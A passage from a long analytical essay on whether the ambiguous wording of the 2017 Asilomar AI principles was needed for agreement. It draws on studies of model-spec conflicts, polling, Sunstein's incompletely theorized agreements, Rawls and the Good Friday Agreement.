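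Even when the principles agreed, people chose against them in 28.9% of pairs in one collection and 14.4% in the other. Razeghi concludes that the principles people write down can differ significantly from those they enforce. That may be right, but some people may have had good reasons that weren't on the list, and GPT-4o may have misapplied the principles. GPT-4o's own choices went against the principles in less than 1% of these pairs, which is unsurprising because it had also judged what the principles favoured.

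Buyl and colleagues warn that more specific principles may conflict less often but may also leave more cases to which none of them applies. If Principle 12 covered only insurers and employers, for instance, it would never conflict with cancer research, but it would also give no guidance on that research.

A longer document doesn't remove the problem either. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's Model Spec, a detailed public document on how its models should behave. They had AI models write more than 300,000 requests, each setting two values from a list of 3,307 against each other. They then gave these requests to 12 models from four companies and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models diverged widely on over 70,000 of the requests.

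Three AI models then judged the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. One judge, OpenAI's o3, was also one of the five. A majority of the judges found fault with all five answers, or couldn't clear them, in 9.7% of the scenarios where the five models disagreed most and in 0.7% of those where they largely agreed. If five quite different answers all fail, there may be no answer that complies with the Model Spec.

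In some of these scenarios, Zhang and colleagues found that two instructions in OpenAI's Model Spec directly contradict each other. Models should assume that users have good intentions, but they should also avoid helping with dangerous activities. If a request could come from a researcher or from someone planning harm, the model breaks one instruction by answering and the other by refusing. OpenAI ranks its own instructions above those of developers and users, but this ranking doesn't resolve conflicts between two of its own instructions.

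Other problems came from ambiguity. One user wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the course because nothing in it was false, while another rejected it because leaving out well-established theories made it inaccurate. A clearer definition of accuracy could settle this disagreement, but it would not resolve the contradiction about good intentions. Overall, the judges agreed only moderately, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

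The researchers designed the scenarios to force trade-offs, so the 9.7% figure doesn't measure how often the Model Spec fails in ordinary use. Still, the result suggests that adding pages of detail to the Asilomar principles would leave some conflicts unresolved and might create others.

To measure ambiguity alone, He and colleagues turned Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models into 56 rules and had five AI models judge whether real chatbot conversations complied with each. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. One of the most disputed rules was that answers should show a desire "solely for humanity's benefit", which is close to the language of Principles 15 and 23. The judges disagreed about it in over 85% of conversations.

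Small changes in wording greatly reduced disagreement about how to apply the rules. One rule required answers to "respect" everyone's privacy, independence, reputation and property, among other things. Researchers changed this to "not infringe upon" them, then had a single model apply both versions under 12 interpretations, some narrow and some broad. The average disagreement fell from 0.345 to 0.096, where 0 means that all 12 interpretations gave the same verdict. The new rule is probably weaker, since an answer that never touches on privacy doesn't infringe it but doesn't obviously respect it either. However, most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning.

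A similar edit could make Principle 12 much clearer. But He and colleagues tested each rule by itself, so their method can't show whether a clearer privacy rule conflicts less with a rule about benefiting people. Greater clarity made no difference in the cancer case, because both principles were already exact.

When tests reveal a contradiction, an AI developer such as OpenAI can amend its document and train its next model on the new version. The Future of Life Institute could add an order of priority to the Asilomar list, but it would have to ask the signatories to endorse the new version, because the one they signed had no such order.

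## Did the agreement depend on leaving the trade-offs open?

An order of priority would probably have cost the list some supporters. So might a definition of "liberty", or a sentence about who has to pay for shared prosperity. Perhaps the participants at Asilomar agreed only because nobody made them choose. As an argument, the suspicion goes like this:

1. The wording of the principles allows incompatible readings.
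2. The participants accepted different readings.
3. Any sharpened version, rewritten so that only one reading remained, would have fallen short of the 90% it needed.
4. So the agreement depended on the open wording.

The argument depends almost entirely on the third premise. If at least one precise version of a principle would have passed, the participants could have agreed on that principle without the ambiguity. The first two premises make the third more likely but don't prove it, because someone who takes "liberty" to mean freedom from interference might also have voted for a text about freedom from domination.

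The first premise is true, since different readings lead to opposite verdicts on cases such as the tutoring firm and the government's files on every adult. The evidence for the second is good but comes from only a few people. Craw and Greene gave conflicting explanations of Principle 14, and Banavar wanted Principle 15 to offer people an opportunity rather than a share. But their interviewer didn't ask them to judge particular cases, so their answers are much better evidence of what each of them had in mind than of which other readings they would have rejected.

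### A model with 100 voters

Suppose 100 people vote on an open text, which can be read as A or B. Each person votes for any text with at least one reading they accept. The table shows three such groups, each of which would give the open text 95 votes.

| | Divided group | Lopsided group | United group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only A | 50 | 32 | 2 |
| Accept only B | 42 | 3 | 1 |
| Accept both | 3 | 60 | 92 |
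| Accept neither | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Votes for the open text** | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| **Votes for a text that means only A** | 53 | 92 | 94 |
| **Votes for a text that means only B** | 45 | 63 | 93 |

Only the divided group needed the open wording, because the united group could have passed either sharpened version and the lopsided group could have passed version A. Someone who knew only that the open text got 95 votes couldn't tell which group had voted.

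The results for the sharpened versions would distinguish the divided group from the united one. The number of people who accept both readings is the votes for A plus the votes for B, minus the votes for the open text. This is 53 + 45 − 95 = 3 in the divided group and 94 + 93 − 95 = 92 in the united group.

The Future of Life Institute collected figures of this kind in its final survey, but its account of the process leaves out both the figures and how the organisers chose between two versions of a principle when both reached 90%. If they took the more popular version, an open text would have beaten a sharp one even in the united group, by 95 votes to 94, because an extra reading can only add votes in this model. So the publication of an open version is not evidence that a sharper one fell short of 90%.

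The model also assumes that voters will approve a text even if they dislike one of its possible readings. Cautious voters might approve a text only if they accept everything it could mean. If everyone in the divided group did that, the open text would get three votes. If just six of the 92 people who accept only one reading notice the other and vote no because of it, the open text gets 89 votes and fails.

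A divided group can therefore reach 90% only if nearly everyone either overlooks the other reading or puts up with it. The participants at Asilomar discussed the wording in small groups and wrote detailed comments, so it is hard to believe that nearly all of them overlooked it. It is more plausible that they put up with it, and at least one supporter described doing roughly that.

### Weld's doubts

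Dan Weld, the computer scientist who strongly backed Principle 12, told the Future of Life Institute that he was "a little bit torn" about signing. He was dissatisfied with the wording and with the list's failure to put the more important principles first. He signed because the spirit of the list seemed right to him and he thought it was important to move forward, even with an imperfect text.

One gap Weld noticed was in Principle 18, which calls for avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons but doesn't specify who has to stop. Weld expected the countries in such a race to blame each other while improving their own weapons.

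Principle 21 is the best example of an unsettled trade-off. It requires efforts to reduce AI's risks, including risks to human survival, to be "commensurate with their expected impact". Weld asked, "How could I disagree?" but thought that people shouldn't spend much time on existential risk, because it distracts from more urgent problems such as unemployment.

Suppose one participant puts the chance of an AI disaster that kills a billion people at one in a million, and another puts it at one in ten. The expected number of deaths is 1,000 for the first and 100 million for the second. Both can vote for Principle 21, although its formula gives the second participant reason to support 100,000 times as much effort. They read the words the same way but disagree about the probability, and the principle lets each of them use their own estimate. One of them would probably have rejected a version that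 named a budget.

Weld's interview is direct evidence that some support depended on what the text left open. But Weld also disliked the open wording, and so did other supporters. Lin wanted a definition of "beneficial", and Havens wanted Principle 14 to rule out price as a barrier. Clearer wording might have made it easier for these people to sign, so it could have gained some votes as well as lost others.

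### Principles that were already fairly definite

Principle 12 suggests that the participants could agree on more than open wording. It says people should have the right to access, manage and control the data they generate, and it passed even though the participants included executives of companies that depend on such data. "Control" and "the data they generate" still have incompatible readings, but the principle makes a much more definite claim against those companies than a call to respect privacy would have.

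Principle 8 is even more definite. An autonomous system that takes part in a judicial decision should provide a satisfactory explanation that a competent human authority can audit. "Satisfactory" is vague, but the principle specifies the setting, the duty and the kind of person who checks the explanation.

Such wording can also lose support by being too narrow. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017) called Principles 7 and 8 helpful but "much too narrow". Principle 7 covers only why an AI system caused harm, whereas Hibbard wanted transparency about what advanced systems are for and how they work.

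The same thing could happen with Principle 15. A sharpened version might require AI to raise everyone's living standards. Someone who also wants workers to keep their share of output could vote for it as a minimum, or reject it because it might become the accepted limit. If most such people would have accepted it as a minimum, the third premise is false for Principle 15, because one sharpened version would have passed. The premise is very hard to establish because it covers any sharpened version.

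### General agreement and particular cases

Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, tested whether people who agree on general principles still agree when they have to apply them. They interviewed random samples of registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Between 94.7% and 98.0% agreed with each of five general statements, such as that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy and that minorities should be free to criticise majority decisions.

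Prothro and Grigg then asked about ten applications. None reached 90% agreement in either city, and on six, agreement was closer to an even split than to unanimity. Most respondents in both cities would have let only taxpayers vote in a referendum on tax-funded projects, and large numbers would have stopped an admitted Communist from giving a speech. If the two cities had needed 90% to adopt a text, as the Asilomar participants did, they could have adopted all five general statements but none of the ten applications.

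Agreement varied with education, which matters when comparing these respondents with a conference of experts. Highly educated people in Ann Arbor reached 90% agreement on three of the ten applications, but those in Tallahassee didn't reach it on any. Over three-quarters of the highly educated in each city still took the undemocratic side on the taxpayers' referendum.

This is good evidence that people who accept a general principle may not accept what follows from it, but it is weaker evidence about ambiguity, because "every citizen" is clear. The voters who excluded people who paid no tax had not applied their own principle. So the participants at Asilomar might have disagreed about particular cases even if each principle had been unambiguous.

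The two situations also differ because the researchers wrote the ten applications themselves, expecting disagreement, and the voters had no chance to discuss or amend them. Femia (1979), in *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed*, disputed both the theory and the evidence behind the study. People's answers were also a poor guide to their actions. In Tallahassee, 42% said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor, yet white residents had not obstructed a Black candidate's campaign there a few months earlier.

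In a later study, "The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles" (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan asked Americans about a driverless car that must either sacrifice its one passenger or kill ten pedestrians. About three-quarters thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. But people were much less willing to buy a car that the law required to behave this way, and that might therefore sacrifice them, than to buy an unregulated one. The participants at Asilomar endorsed benefits for "as many people as possible" without having to say what they would give up to provide those benefits.

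Some recent polling includes a trade-off, though loosely. In polling for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a 2026 text on keeping people in charge of AI, Americans chose between an approach that emphasised human control and accountability and one that emphasised speed and minimal regulation. They also gave their views on particular principles, including a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and controllably, which 69% supported and 9% opposed. Excluding people who took neither side, support was about 88%, just below the 90% that Asilomar required. The pollsters did not ask how many years people would wait for a new cancer drug in exchange for the ban, and support might fall if they did.

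*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, found that 68% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority than it had at the time. That is far below 90%, even though the survey defined safety broadly and respondents were not asked to weigh it against anything else. The wider field may simply have been harder to unite than the people the Institute invited. The survey also found that researchers had relatively little trust in the military and much more in organisations such as the UN, whereas the American public rated the US military among the most trustworthy bodies to manage AI in the public interest. Both groups could agree that AI should benefit everyone and still disagree about who should ensure that it does.

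### Other lists of AI principles

Other sets of AI guidelines show a similar pattern. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena compared 84 of them in their 2019 review. No principle appeared in all 84, but five each appeared in more than half: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. The documents differed substantially over what these principles mean, why they matter, whom and what they apply to, and how to put them into practice.

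The subjects of the five Asilomar principles were less common. Privacy appeared in 47 of the 84 documents, freedom or autonomy in 34, dignity in 13 and solidarity, the closest match to shared prosperity, in only six. Most of the documents left out sharing, so open wording doesn't guarantee that everybody will endorse it.

Jessica Fjeld and colleagues (2020) found more overlap among 36 prominent documents, including the Asilomar list. All 36 dealt with fairness and nearly all with privacy. But Downes, in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that this apparent convergence comes with what Fjeld and colleagues call a "wide and thorny gap" between stating these concepts and achieving them. That gap is a different problem from ambiguity, because two companies could mean the same thing by fairness and both fail to achieve it.

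These reviews support the first two premises for AI principles in general, but they weaken the third. Many companies that wrote their own guidelines also chose open wording, even though they didn't need anyone else's vote, so the 90% rule can't explain their choice. The rule may not be the main reason for the open wording at Asilomar either. The organisers started from existing documents and very probably took the key phrase of Principle 14 from the Partnership on AI, so the phrase was already open before anyone at the conference voted on it.

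### California's resolutions

California's 2018 resolution supporting the principles passed both houses with no votes against. An analysis for the California State Assembly called a 2023 resolution "virtually identical" and listed no registered supporters or opponents. The 2023 resolution's operative sentence expresses support for the principles as "guiding values". The sentence is reproduced in *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. AGORA lists the resolution as enacted on 30 November 2024, but this may be a mistake, because that was the last day of the legislative session, when unfinished measures lapse.

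The Assembly's analysis also describes the principles as intended to put people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits. Many signatories would have found this reading surprising, since none of the 23 principles mentions profits. A legislator who relied on that description could easily have endorsed something different from what an IBM researcher endorsed by signing the list.

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow safety plans. More than 20 legislators voted against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The contrast with the Asilomar resolution fits the argument that open wording wins agreement, but SB 1047 was more precise and also would have been binding. A precise resolution with no legal force might have passed as easily as the Asilomar one.

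### International declarations

Governments can refuse even a very general text. About 60 countries, including France, China and India, signed the declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain did not. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration, but that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and didn't deal well enough with national security.

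If Britain's explanation is true, open wording kept it from signing the Paris declaration. Some critics suspected that it refused in order to stay close to Washington, which the government denied.

A year later, more than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration, including China, the United States and Britain. The last two had refused to endorse the Paris declaration. Their change of position may support the argument, since the New Delhi declaration required very little of its signatories and relied on voluntary, non-binding initiatives. But the Paris declaration wasn't binding either, and the host, the agenda and the diplomacy had all changed.

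The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is a better test of whether a precisely worded text can win broad agreement. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed it, compared with the 5,720 signatures that the Future of Life Institute counts for the Asilomar principles. Its signatories include Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, formerly Barack Obama's national security adviser. People with opposed politics can therefore agree to a specific demand, at least when the dispute doesn't follow party lines.

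The number of signatures doesn't refute the third premise, though. With the 53% support it has in the divided group, reading A could collect 530,000 signatures from a million people, while an open text with 95% support would collect only 9,500 from ten thousand. Unlike a petition, Asilomar required support from a share of a particular group.

The sharper demand changed who signed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed the Asilomar principles, including the one that allows superintelligence only for the good of all humanity, but did not sign the call for a ban. Neither did the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Their absence fits the idea that people are less willing to sign a definite text when they would have to give something up. Even the call for a ban leaves open how many scientists make a consensus and how much public support is "strong".

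A later conference at Asilomar adopted principles without needing attendees to vote for them. In 2026, after more than 100 experts had deliberated at a meeting on AI in nuclear and biological security, the meeting's secretariat adopted its own principles, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Organisers who adopt principles this way can make them as precise as they like, but they can't claim that 90% of the experts agreed to them.

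### Who refused at Asilomar

The best evidence would come from participants who voted against a principle or declined to sign, but the Institute published only the names of supporters. Critics such as the German scientists explained their objections, but they did not attend the conference, so they can't tell us why a participant voted no.

Up to 14 people could oppose a principle without defeating it, and they didn't have to be the same 14 each time. Across 23 principles, that allowed 322 votes against. If the votes were spread evenly enough, every participant could have rejected two principles and all 23 would still have passed.

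By the same arithmetic, a more specific version could easily have failed, since 15 opponents would have been enough to block it. If Principle 15 had called for a tax on the owners of AI companies, 15 participants could plausibly have voted no, because many participants owned, ran or worked for such companies. This is a guess about their votes, though, and some rich technologists support higher taxes.

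### Haste, breadth and common ground

The wording could also be open for reasons that have little to do with winning votes, such as haste. If a group had spent both of its two-hour breakout sessions on the 23 principles, it would have had about ten minutes for each, which isn't long enough to settle what liberty is. Haste may explain why the first version was rough, although the organisers had surveyed the attendees at length before the conference. It doesn't explain why the text has stayed the same for almost ten years, when the organisers could have proposed sharper wording.

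The breadth of the principles explains their ambiguity better than the need for agreement does. They apply to spam filters, medical software and superintelligence, and a sentence that covers all of these has to be general. Principle 8 can be more specific because it covers only judicial decisions.

The 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA supports this explanation. Its participants agreed on fairly specific safeguards, including physical and biological barriers to keep new organisms inside the laboratory, which became the basis of US funding rules the next year. Blue and Hogan recount that Paul Berg, who organised the meeting, attributed its success to a focus on plausible risks that technical experts could address. The scientists also had a strong reason to settle the details. They had voluntarily paused some of their research and wanted to resume it, whereas nobody's work depended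 on reaching agreement in 2017.

But the narrow focus in 1975 kept many social and ethical questions off the agenda. Scientists, lawyers and ethicists met in 2000 to consider whether the approach still worked, and concluded that it didn't. Views on biotechnology had become so polarised that consensus was difficult or impossible, and commercial interests had undermined trust in scientists who regulated themselves. Both problems apply to a text on how to share the profits of AI.

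Participants may also have had real common ground. Lin told Conn that the list resembled a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones, because it brought together principles that others had already proposed. If the organisers kept what many earlier reports had in common, they would have started with ideas that most participants accepted. The invitations could also have helped, since like-minded guests would agree more readily. Blue and Hogan argue that the closed conference promoted the Institute's own concern with the distant future. However, Weld was openly sceptical about existential risk, so the guests didn't agree about everything.

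These explanations can all be partly true, and they probably apply to different principles. Principle 12 supports the argument least, because it passed with fairly definite wording and its supporters wanted real control over data. Principle 13 supports it better. If it had omitted "unreasonably", it would have banned every use of personal data that curtails anyone's liberty, including court-approved searches, and few participants could have accepted that. An exact threshold would have had to satisfy both civil libertarians and people who trust governments with more power. Principle 15 would probably have failed if it had named a tax, but might have passed if it had called only for higher living standards.

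There is too little evidence to say whether agreement on Principles 11 and 14 depended on leaving the trade-offs open. A version of Principle 11 that put universal rights above local customs might well have reached 90% agreement at a conference of mostly Americans and Europeans, then lost support elsewhere. If the Institute still has its final survey, it could answer much of the question by publishing the competing versions and the votes for each, without revealing how any participant voted.

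## Whether open wording is a merit or a fault

The open wording need not be a mistake, even if the participants could agree only because it left trade-offs unresolved. People have deliberately used open wording in constitutions and peace agreements, and some of these texts have worked for decades. Whether the Asilomar principles can be defended in the same way depends on what people can do when they disagree about what the words mean.

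### What the supporters said

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute defended the open wording of "beneficial" in Principle 1, telling Gizmodo, "We hope people will interpret it in many ways." He wanted developers to think about the consequences of their tools instead of just making them "better, stronger, and faster". On this view, two developers who reach different conclusions about what is beneficial can both have done their duty.

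Open wording works well for Principle 1, because one laboratory can work on crop diseases and another on hearing aids without conflict. It works less well for principles that protect people from developers. If Petra, the runner with the heart-monitoring app, thinks "control" means a veto and the company thinks it means a right to see her file, they can't both get what they want, and the company's reading will prevail because the company holds the data.

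Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist and philosopher, told Conn that principles have to be general enough for people to agree on but not "completely empty". He thought good principles leave room for interpretation and "signal two or more things that need to be balanced". His example was Principle 6, which calls for AI systems to be safe, and verifiably so where feasible. A mathematical proof of safety may be impossible, but weaker evidence may not be enough when there is a small risk of catastrophe.

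Principle 11 does fairly well by Greene's standard because it names several ideals that can conflict. Principle 13 does not specify what can outweigh liberty, and Principle 12 includes nothing to weigh against the right to control data.

Greene also argued that people should declare AI a common good before anyone knew who would control the most powerful systems, because whoever gains that power will have a selfish reason to reject the idea. This is a good reason to have published something in 2017, since a group that spent ten years defining "benefit" might have finished only after it was clear who had that control.

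But the same argument is also a reason for precise wording. An early promise restrains the winner only if its meaning is fixed before the winner has a reason to choose a convenient interpretation. Hibbard, an AI researcher who refused to sign the principles, pointed out that Principles 14 and 15 could mean "subsistence welfare payments" for people who lose their jobs and enormous wealth for the owners of AI. An owner who endorsed both principles in 2017 could bring about that outcome and still claim to have kept the promise.

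Patrick Lin defended unenforced principles by telling Gizmodo that the United States had never joined the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines, but followed it anyway because breaking such a strong norm would be politically damaging. His example shows that a norm can influence a country that isn't legally bound by it, but the treaty bans a particular kind of weapon, so the example doesn't show that an ambiguous norm can do the same. When the United States agreed to supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in November 2024, everyone could see that it was departing from the norm. By contrast, people still disagree about whether Anthropic departed from Principle 14 when it limited access to Claude Mythos Preview.

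Lin didn't expect too much of principles, either. In the interview with Conn, he called them "much better than nothing" but predicted "a rough ride" if they were the main line of defence.

### Agreeing without reasons and agreeing without applications

The legal scholar Sunstein (1994) gave the best-known defence of open agreements in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*. He calls an agreement "incompletely theorized" when people accept it but leave the underlying theory, particular cases or both unsettled.

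People who leave out the theory agree on a rule or a result but not on the reasons for it. Some want to protect endangered species out of duty to nature, others to keep ecosystems stable, and others because an obscure plant might yield a medicine, but they can still support the same law. Sunstein also describes how the seven members of the US Sentencing Commission set guidelines for criminal punishment. They couldn't agree how to rank crimes by seriousness, and they lacked the evidence to base detailed sentences on deterrence, so they relied mainly on the average sentences judges had given in the past.

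The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is the most famous example. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that people with violently opposed beliefs had agreed on a list of rights, on condition that nobody asked them why. A Christian might oppose slavery because God made every person, and a utilitarian because of the suffering it causes. In December 1948 the United Nations adopted the declaration by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions.

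Maritain was introducing the results of a survey by UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, and later writers used the survey as proof that human rights are universal. Goodale, in *Letters to the Contrary*, finds that implausible. UNESCO's 1949 book contained 30 responses, and Goodale found 22 more in the archives, as well as letters from people who refused to take part. One was from Morris Ernst, a cofounder of the American Civil Liberties Union, who thought the era of "passing general resolutions in regard to liberty and freedom" was over. These doubts weaken the claim that the whole world agreed, but they don't affect Maritain's logical point that people can agree on a right for different reasons.

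People can agree on an abstraction but not on how to apply it. They may all believe in liberty, for instance, but disagree about whether the law should make employers provide health care. Legislators often do this when they create a regulator and require it to do what is "feasible" or "reasonable". Sunstein observes that people who took no part in the agreement then have to work out what it means.

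We can tell which kind of agreement a principle represents by giving its supporters a case and seeing whether they reach the same verdict. Principle 12 comes closest to agreement without shared reasons. Some of its supporters valued the right to a persona, others the money that data is worth, and others public trust, but all would presumably require an app to show people the messages they had typed. Their reasons still lead to different verdicts on harder cases, such as the €200 contract that let an insurer profile Petra permanently.

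Principles 11 and 13 are agreements on abstractions. People who all support dignity disagree about whether an AI assistant should help Claire request assisted dying, and the Pentagon and Anthropic could both have endorsed Principle 13 throughout their dispute. Supporters of Principles 14 and 15 disagree about both the reasons for them and how to apply them. Yoshua Bengio wanted shared prosperity partly for safety, while Guruduth Banavar wanted people to have only an opportunity to earn it. Sunstein also recognises this combination, as when people oppose racial discrimination but share neither a theory of equality nor a view on affirmative action.

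Sunstein's lectures mainly defend agreement on particular results, and only some of his reasons also support agreement on abstract principles. One is that busy people can't work out a complete theory. This applied to the Asilomar participants, who had two short breakout sessions. Another is that people can live together more easily if they don't attack each other's deepest beliefs unnecessarily. A third is that an incomplete agreement can adapt. Few people in 2017 imagined that millions would confide in AI characters, but Principle 12 covers what they type.

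Sunstein's central reason for favoring incompletely theorized agreements doesn't carry over to the Asilomar principles. Judges have to decide who wins, and agreeing on the result lets them do so without first agreeing on a theory of justice. An agreement that AI must not unreasonably curtail liberty doesn't decide whether a city may scan faces at its station. In Sunstein (1995), *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, people who disagree about an abstraction move to something more particular, whereas the Asilomar drafters mostly moved from disagreement about particulars to an abstraction.

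Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, defends abstractions such as freedom of speech, which help people who disagree to write a constitution. He adds that people living under the constitution then need to agree on particular doctrines and practices. In a passage quoted by the Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), he notes that people can accept a general aspiration while still unclear about what it means. Berg (2019), in *Incomplete Ideal Theory*, similarly argues that incomplete agreements can help a society make progress over time. The defence therefore extends to abstractions, but it is much stronger when somebody goes on to settle particular cases.

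Richard Stevens, a lawyer writing for the website Mind Matters, contrasts the American Bill of Rights with the Soviet constitution, which guaranteed extensive rights in a country known for prison camps. He concludes that people who want liberty must spell out their rights. But the Fourth Amendment bans "unreasonable searches and seizures", which is hardly clearer than "unreasonably curtail" in Principle 13. American courts have worked out what counts as unreasonable through two centuries of cases. In 2018, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's phone location records. The Soviet Union lacked independent courts that could do the same, and this was a bigger problem than any lack of detail in its constitution.

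### Rawls's overlapping consensus

John Rawls may seem to provide a better argument for the principles. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he hoped for an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different religions and philosophies all support the same political arrangements, each for their own moral reasons. Sunstein notes that Rawls was more interested than Sunstein himself in how people who disagree about particulars can agree on abstractions.

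However, Rawls wanted people to agree on much more than the word "liberty". His proposed arrangements would list basic liberties and give them special priority over general economic gains. In Rawls's terms, the Asilomar participants agreed on the concept of liberty, but an overlapping consensus requires at least a family of similar conceptions.

Rawls also distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce that each side keeps only while it is too weak to win. Two companies might promise to share the benefits of AI because neither knows which will build the most powerful system. If the winner keeps the promise, their agreement was at least partly moral, but if it reinterprets the promise to suit itself, the agreement was probably a truce. Greene hoped to create norms that would hold even after one side had won, but the 2017 vote couldn't show whether he had succeeded.

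### Ambiguity in the Good Friday Agreement

Diplomats use the term "constructive ambiguity" for wording that each side can accept under its own interpretation. This method worked in one part and failed in another part of the Good Friday Agreement of April 1998, which largely ended three decades of violence in Northern Ireland.

The ambiguity succeeded on the question of whether Northern Ireland should belong to the United Kingdom or a united Ireland. Under the Good Friday Agreement, which 71% of voters in Northern Ireland approved in May 1998, Northern Ireland would stay in the UK until a majority of its people voted to leave. Unionists could see this as protection for the union and nationalists as a route out of it. Filardo-Llamas, a linguist, argues that the success of the peace process depended largely on such nuances. Whitten (2020), in *The Belfast ‘Good Friday’ Agreement and Unconstructive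 Ambiguity*, counts the ambiguity about identity and constitutional hopes among the agreement's great triumphs.

The failure concerned weapons. The parties promised to use "any influence they may have" to get paramilitary groups to disarm within two years. Sinn Féin, the party linked to the Irish Republican Army (IRA), read this as a duty to try. Unionists expected the IRA to disarm, and refused to keep sharing power while it kept its weapons. Britain suspended the new government for several months in 2000 and again from 2002 to 2007. The IRA did not finish disarming until 2005.

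BICC, a German peace research institute, found that the weapons mattered far more as symbols than for their military use, which helps explain why neither side would give way. In *Cooking the Fudge*, Mitchell describes how the parties responded to the agreement's ambiguities with ambiguous strategies of their own, and uses this to explain why the instability lasted and how it ended.

Under either reading of the Good Friday Agreement's constitutional terms, Northern Ireland stayed in the UK for the time being, and a vote would settle the matter if opinion changed. The weapons clause, however, set a deadline, and when that deadline passed in 2000, the two sides disagreed about whether anyone had broken a promise. An ambiguity can evidently last if both readings require the same conduct for now and people have a way to choose between them later.

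Even when ambiguous wording succeeds, as in the Good Friday Agreement, someone still has to interpret it. The British minister for Northern Ireland must call a vote on Irish unity if a majority seems likely to support it, but the agreement doesn't set out how to judge that likelihood. Lonergan and Borges de Carvalho (2023) argue that Britain has a duty of good faith to explain how it would decide. Whitten recounts that after Brexit, the British government and the EU both cited the agreement in support of opposite positions.

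In 2017 many of the Asilomar principles resembled the constitutional question, because little yet depended on what they meant. By 2026 they were closer to the weapons clause. Anthropic had to decide in April who could use Mythos, and a bankruptcy court had to decide in December whether Character.AI could transfer its users' chats. People who disagreed about what the principles meant had no agreed vote or tribunal to settle the question.

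### Who decides what the words mean

Bartosch and colleagues, a group of German scientists, asked who has the right to define the principles' terms and who decides what is good when a technology affects people who never chose to use it. They wanted democratic institutions to set the objectives and the state to punish violations. They disliked Principle 3, which calls for "constructive and healthy exchange" between researchers and policy-makers, because they thought elected lawmakers are not on the same level as an industry group.

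A defender can reply that the open wording was the more modest choice, because a private institute had no authority to define liberty for the world. The wording left that decision to parliaments and courts, and the EU has since written detailed rules on face recognition. This is a good reply wherever such laws exist. Elsewhere, the developer decides by default what liberty means, so the open wording increases the developer's power.

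Hibbard argued that unless the public knows how AI systems work and what they are for, it has to trust "technology elites" to follow the principles and resolve their ambiguities reasonably. He cited Volkswagen, which hid software in its cars to cheat emissions tests, as one of many historical examples of misplaced trust. He refused to sign the principles partly because he thought signing would imply that he accepted their lack of a broad transparency principle.

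Transparency would expose a company that secretly broke its own rules, but it wouldn't settle what the rules should be. Anthropic published its reasons for restricting Mythos, along with the number of partners and some results, but people who read all this could still disagree about whether the company had empowered as many people as possible. The public needs to know what a company is doing, and it also needs someone outside the company to decide whether those actions comply with the principles.

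Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, explains how medicine can rely on equally abstract principles, such as respect for autonomy. Doctors share the aim of helping patients and have a legal duty to put patients' interests first. They also have a long professional history, established ways of turning principles into practice, and licensing boards and courts that can punish them. AI developers come from many fields, owe their main duty to their employers' shareholders and can usually work without a licence.

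A doctor who interprets "autonomy" to suit themselves may have to answer to an ethics committee, while a developer who does the same may answer only to a manager. Mittelstadt says that ambiguity at best lets people adapt principles to local circumstances and at worst hides fundamental disagreement. He adds that a consensus on principles doesn't justify the rules somebody later derives from them. For example, if 90% of the participants supported Principle 13, it doesn't follow that 90% supported any company's surveillance policy.

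Mittelstadt's evidence also weakens Lin's claim about unenforced norms. He cites a meta-analysis which found that merely having a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour at work. Codes helped only when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. Lin was aware that a professional code would be hard to impose. He told Conn that there is "no AI community", only a patchwork of programmers, engineers and data scientists.

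Medicine didn't start with all these institutions, however. The Nuremberg Code followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the American reforms of the 1970s followed a study that left Black men with syphilis untreated. A principle can come first and help people see why they need an institution. Mittelstadt wants some of those institutions built for AI, including licences for developers of high-risk systems, independent audits and published case studies. He regards disagreement as a normal part of ethics and doesn't ask for wording that would end it.

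More recent research supports both sides. In 2025, He and colleagues found in experiments that small edits made AI models interpret rules much more consistently, which suggests that developers are acquiring one of the methods medicine already had. But Razeghi argued in 2026 that general principles rarely decide particular cases, which implies that somebody will always have to use judgement, however well a developer edits the text.

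Blue and Hogan object more to who wrote the principles than to their wording. They criticise the Institute's focus on the distant future and a process that, they argue, gave the public little chance to take part and strengthened the industry's control over the rules. They note that leading critics such as Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini were absent. They also quote Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 Asilomar meeting, as warning that once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late" for scientists to agree with the public on how to regulate it.

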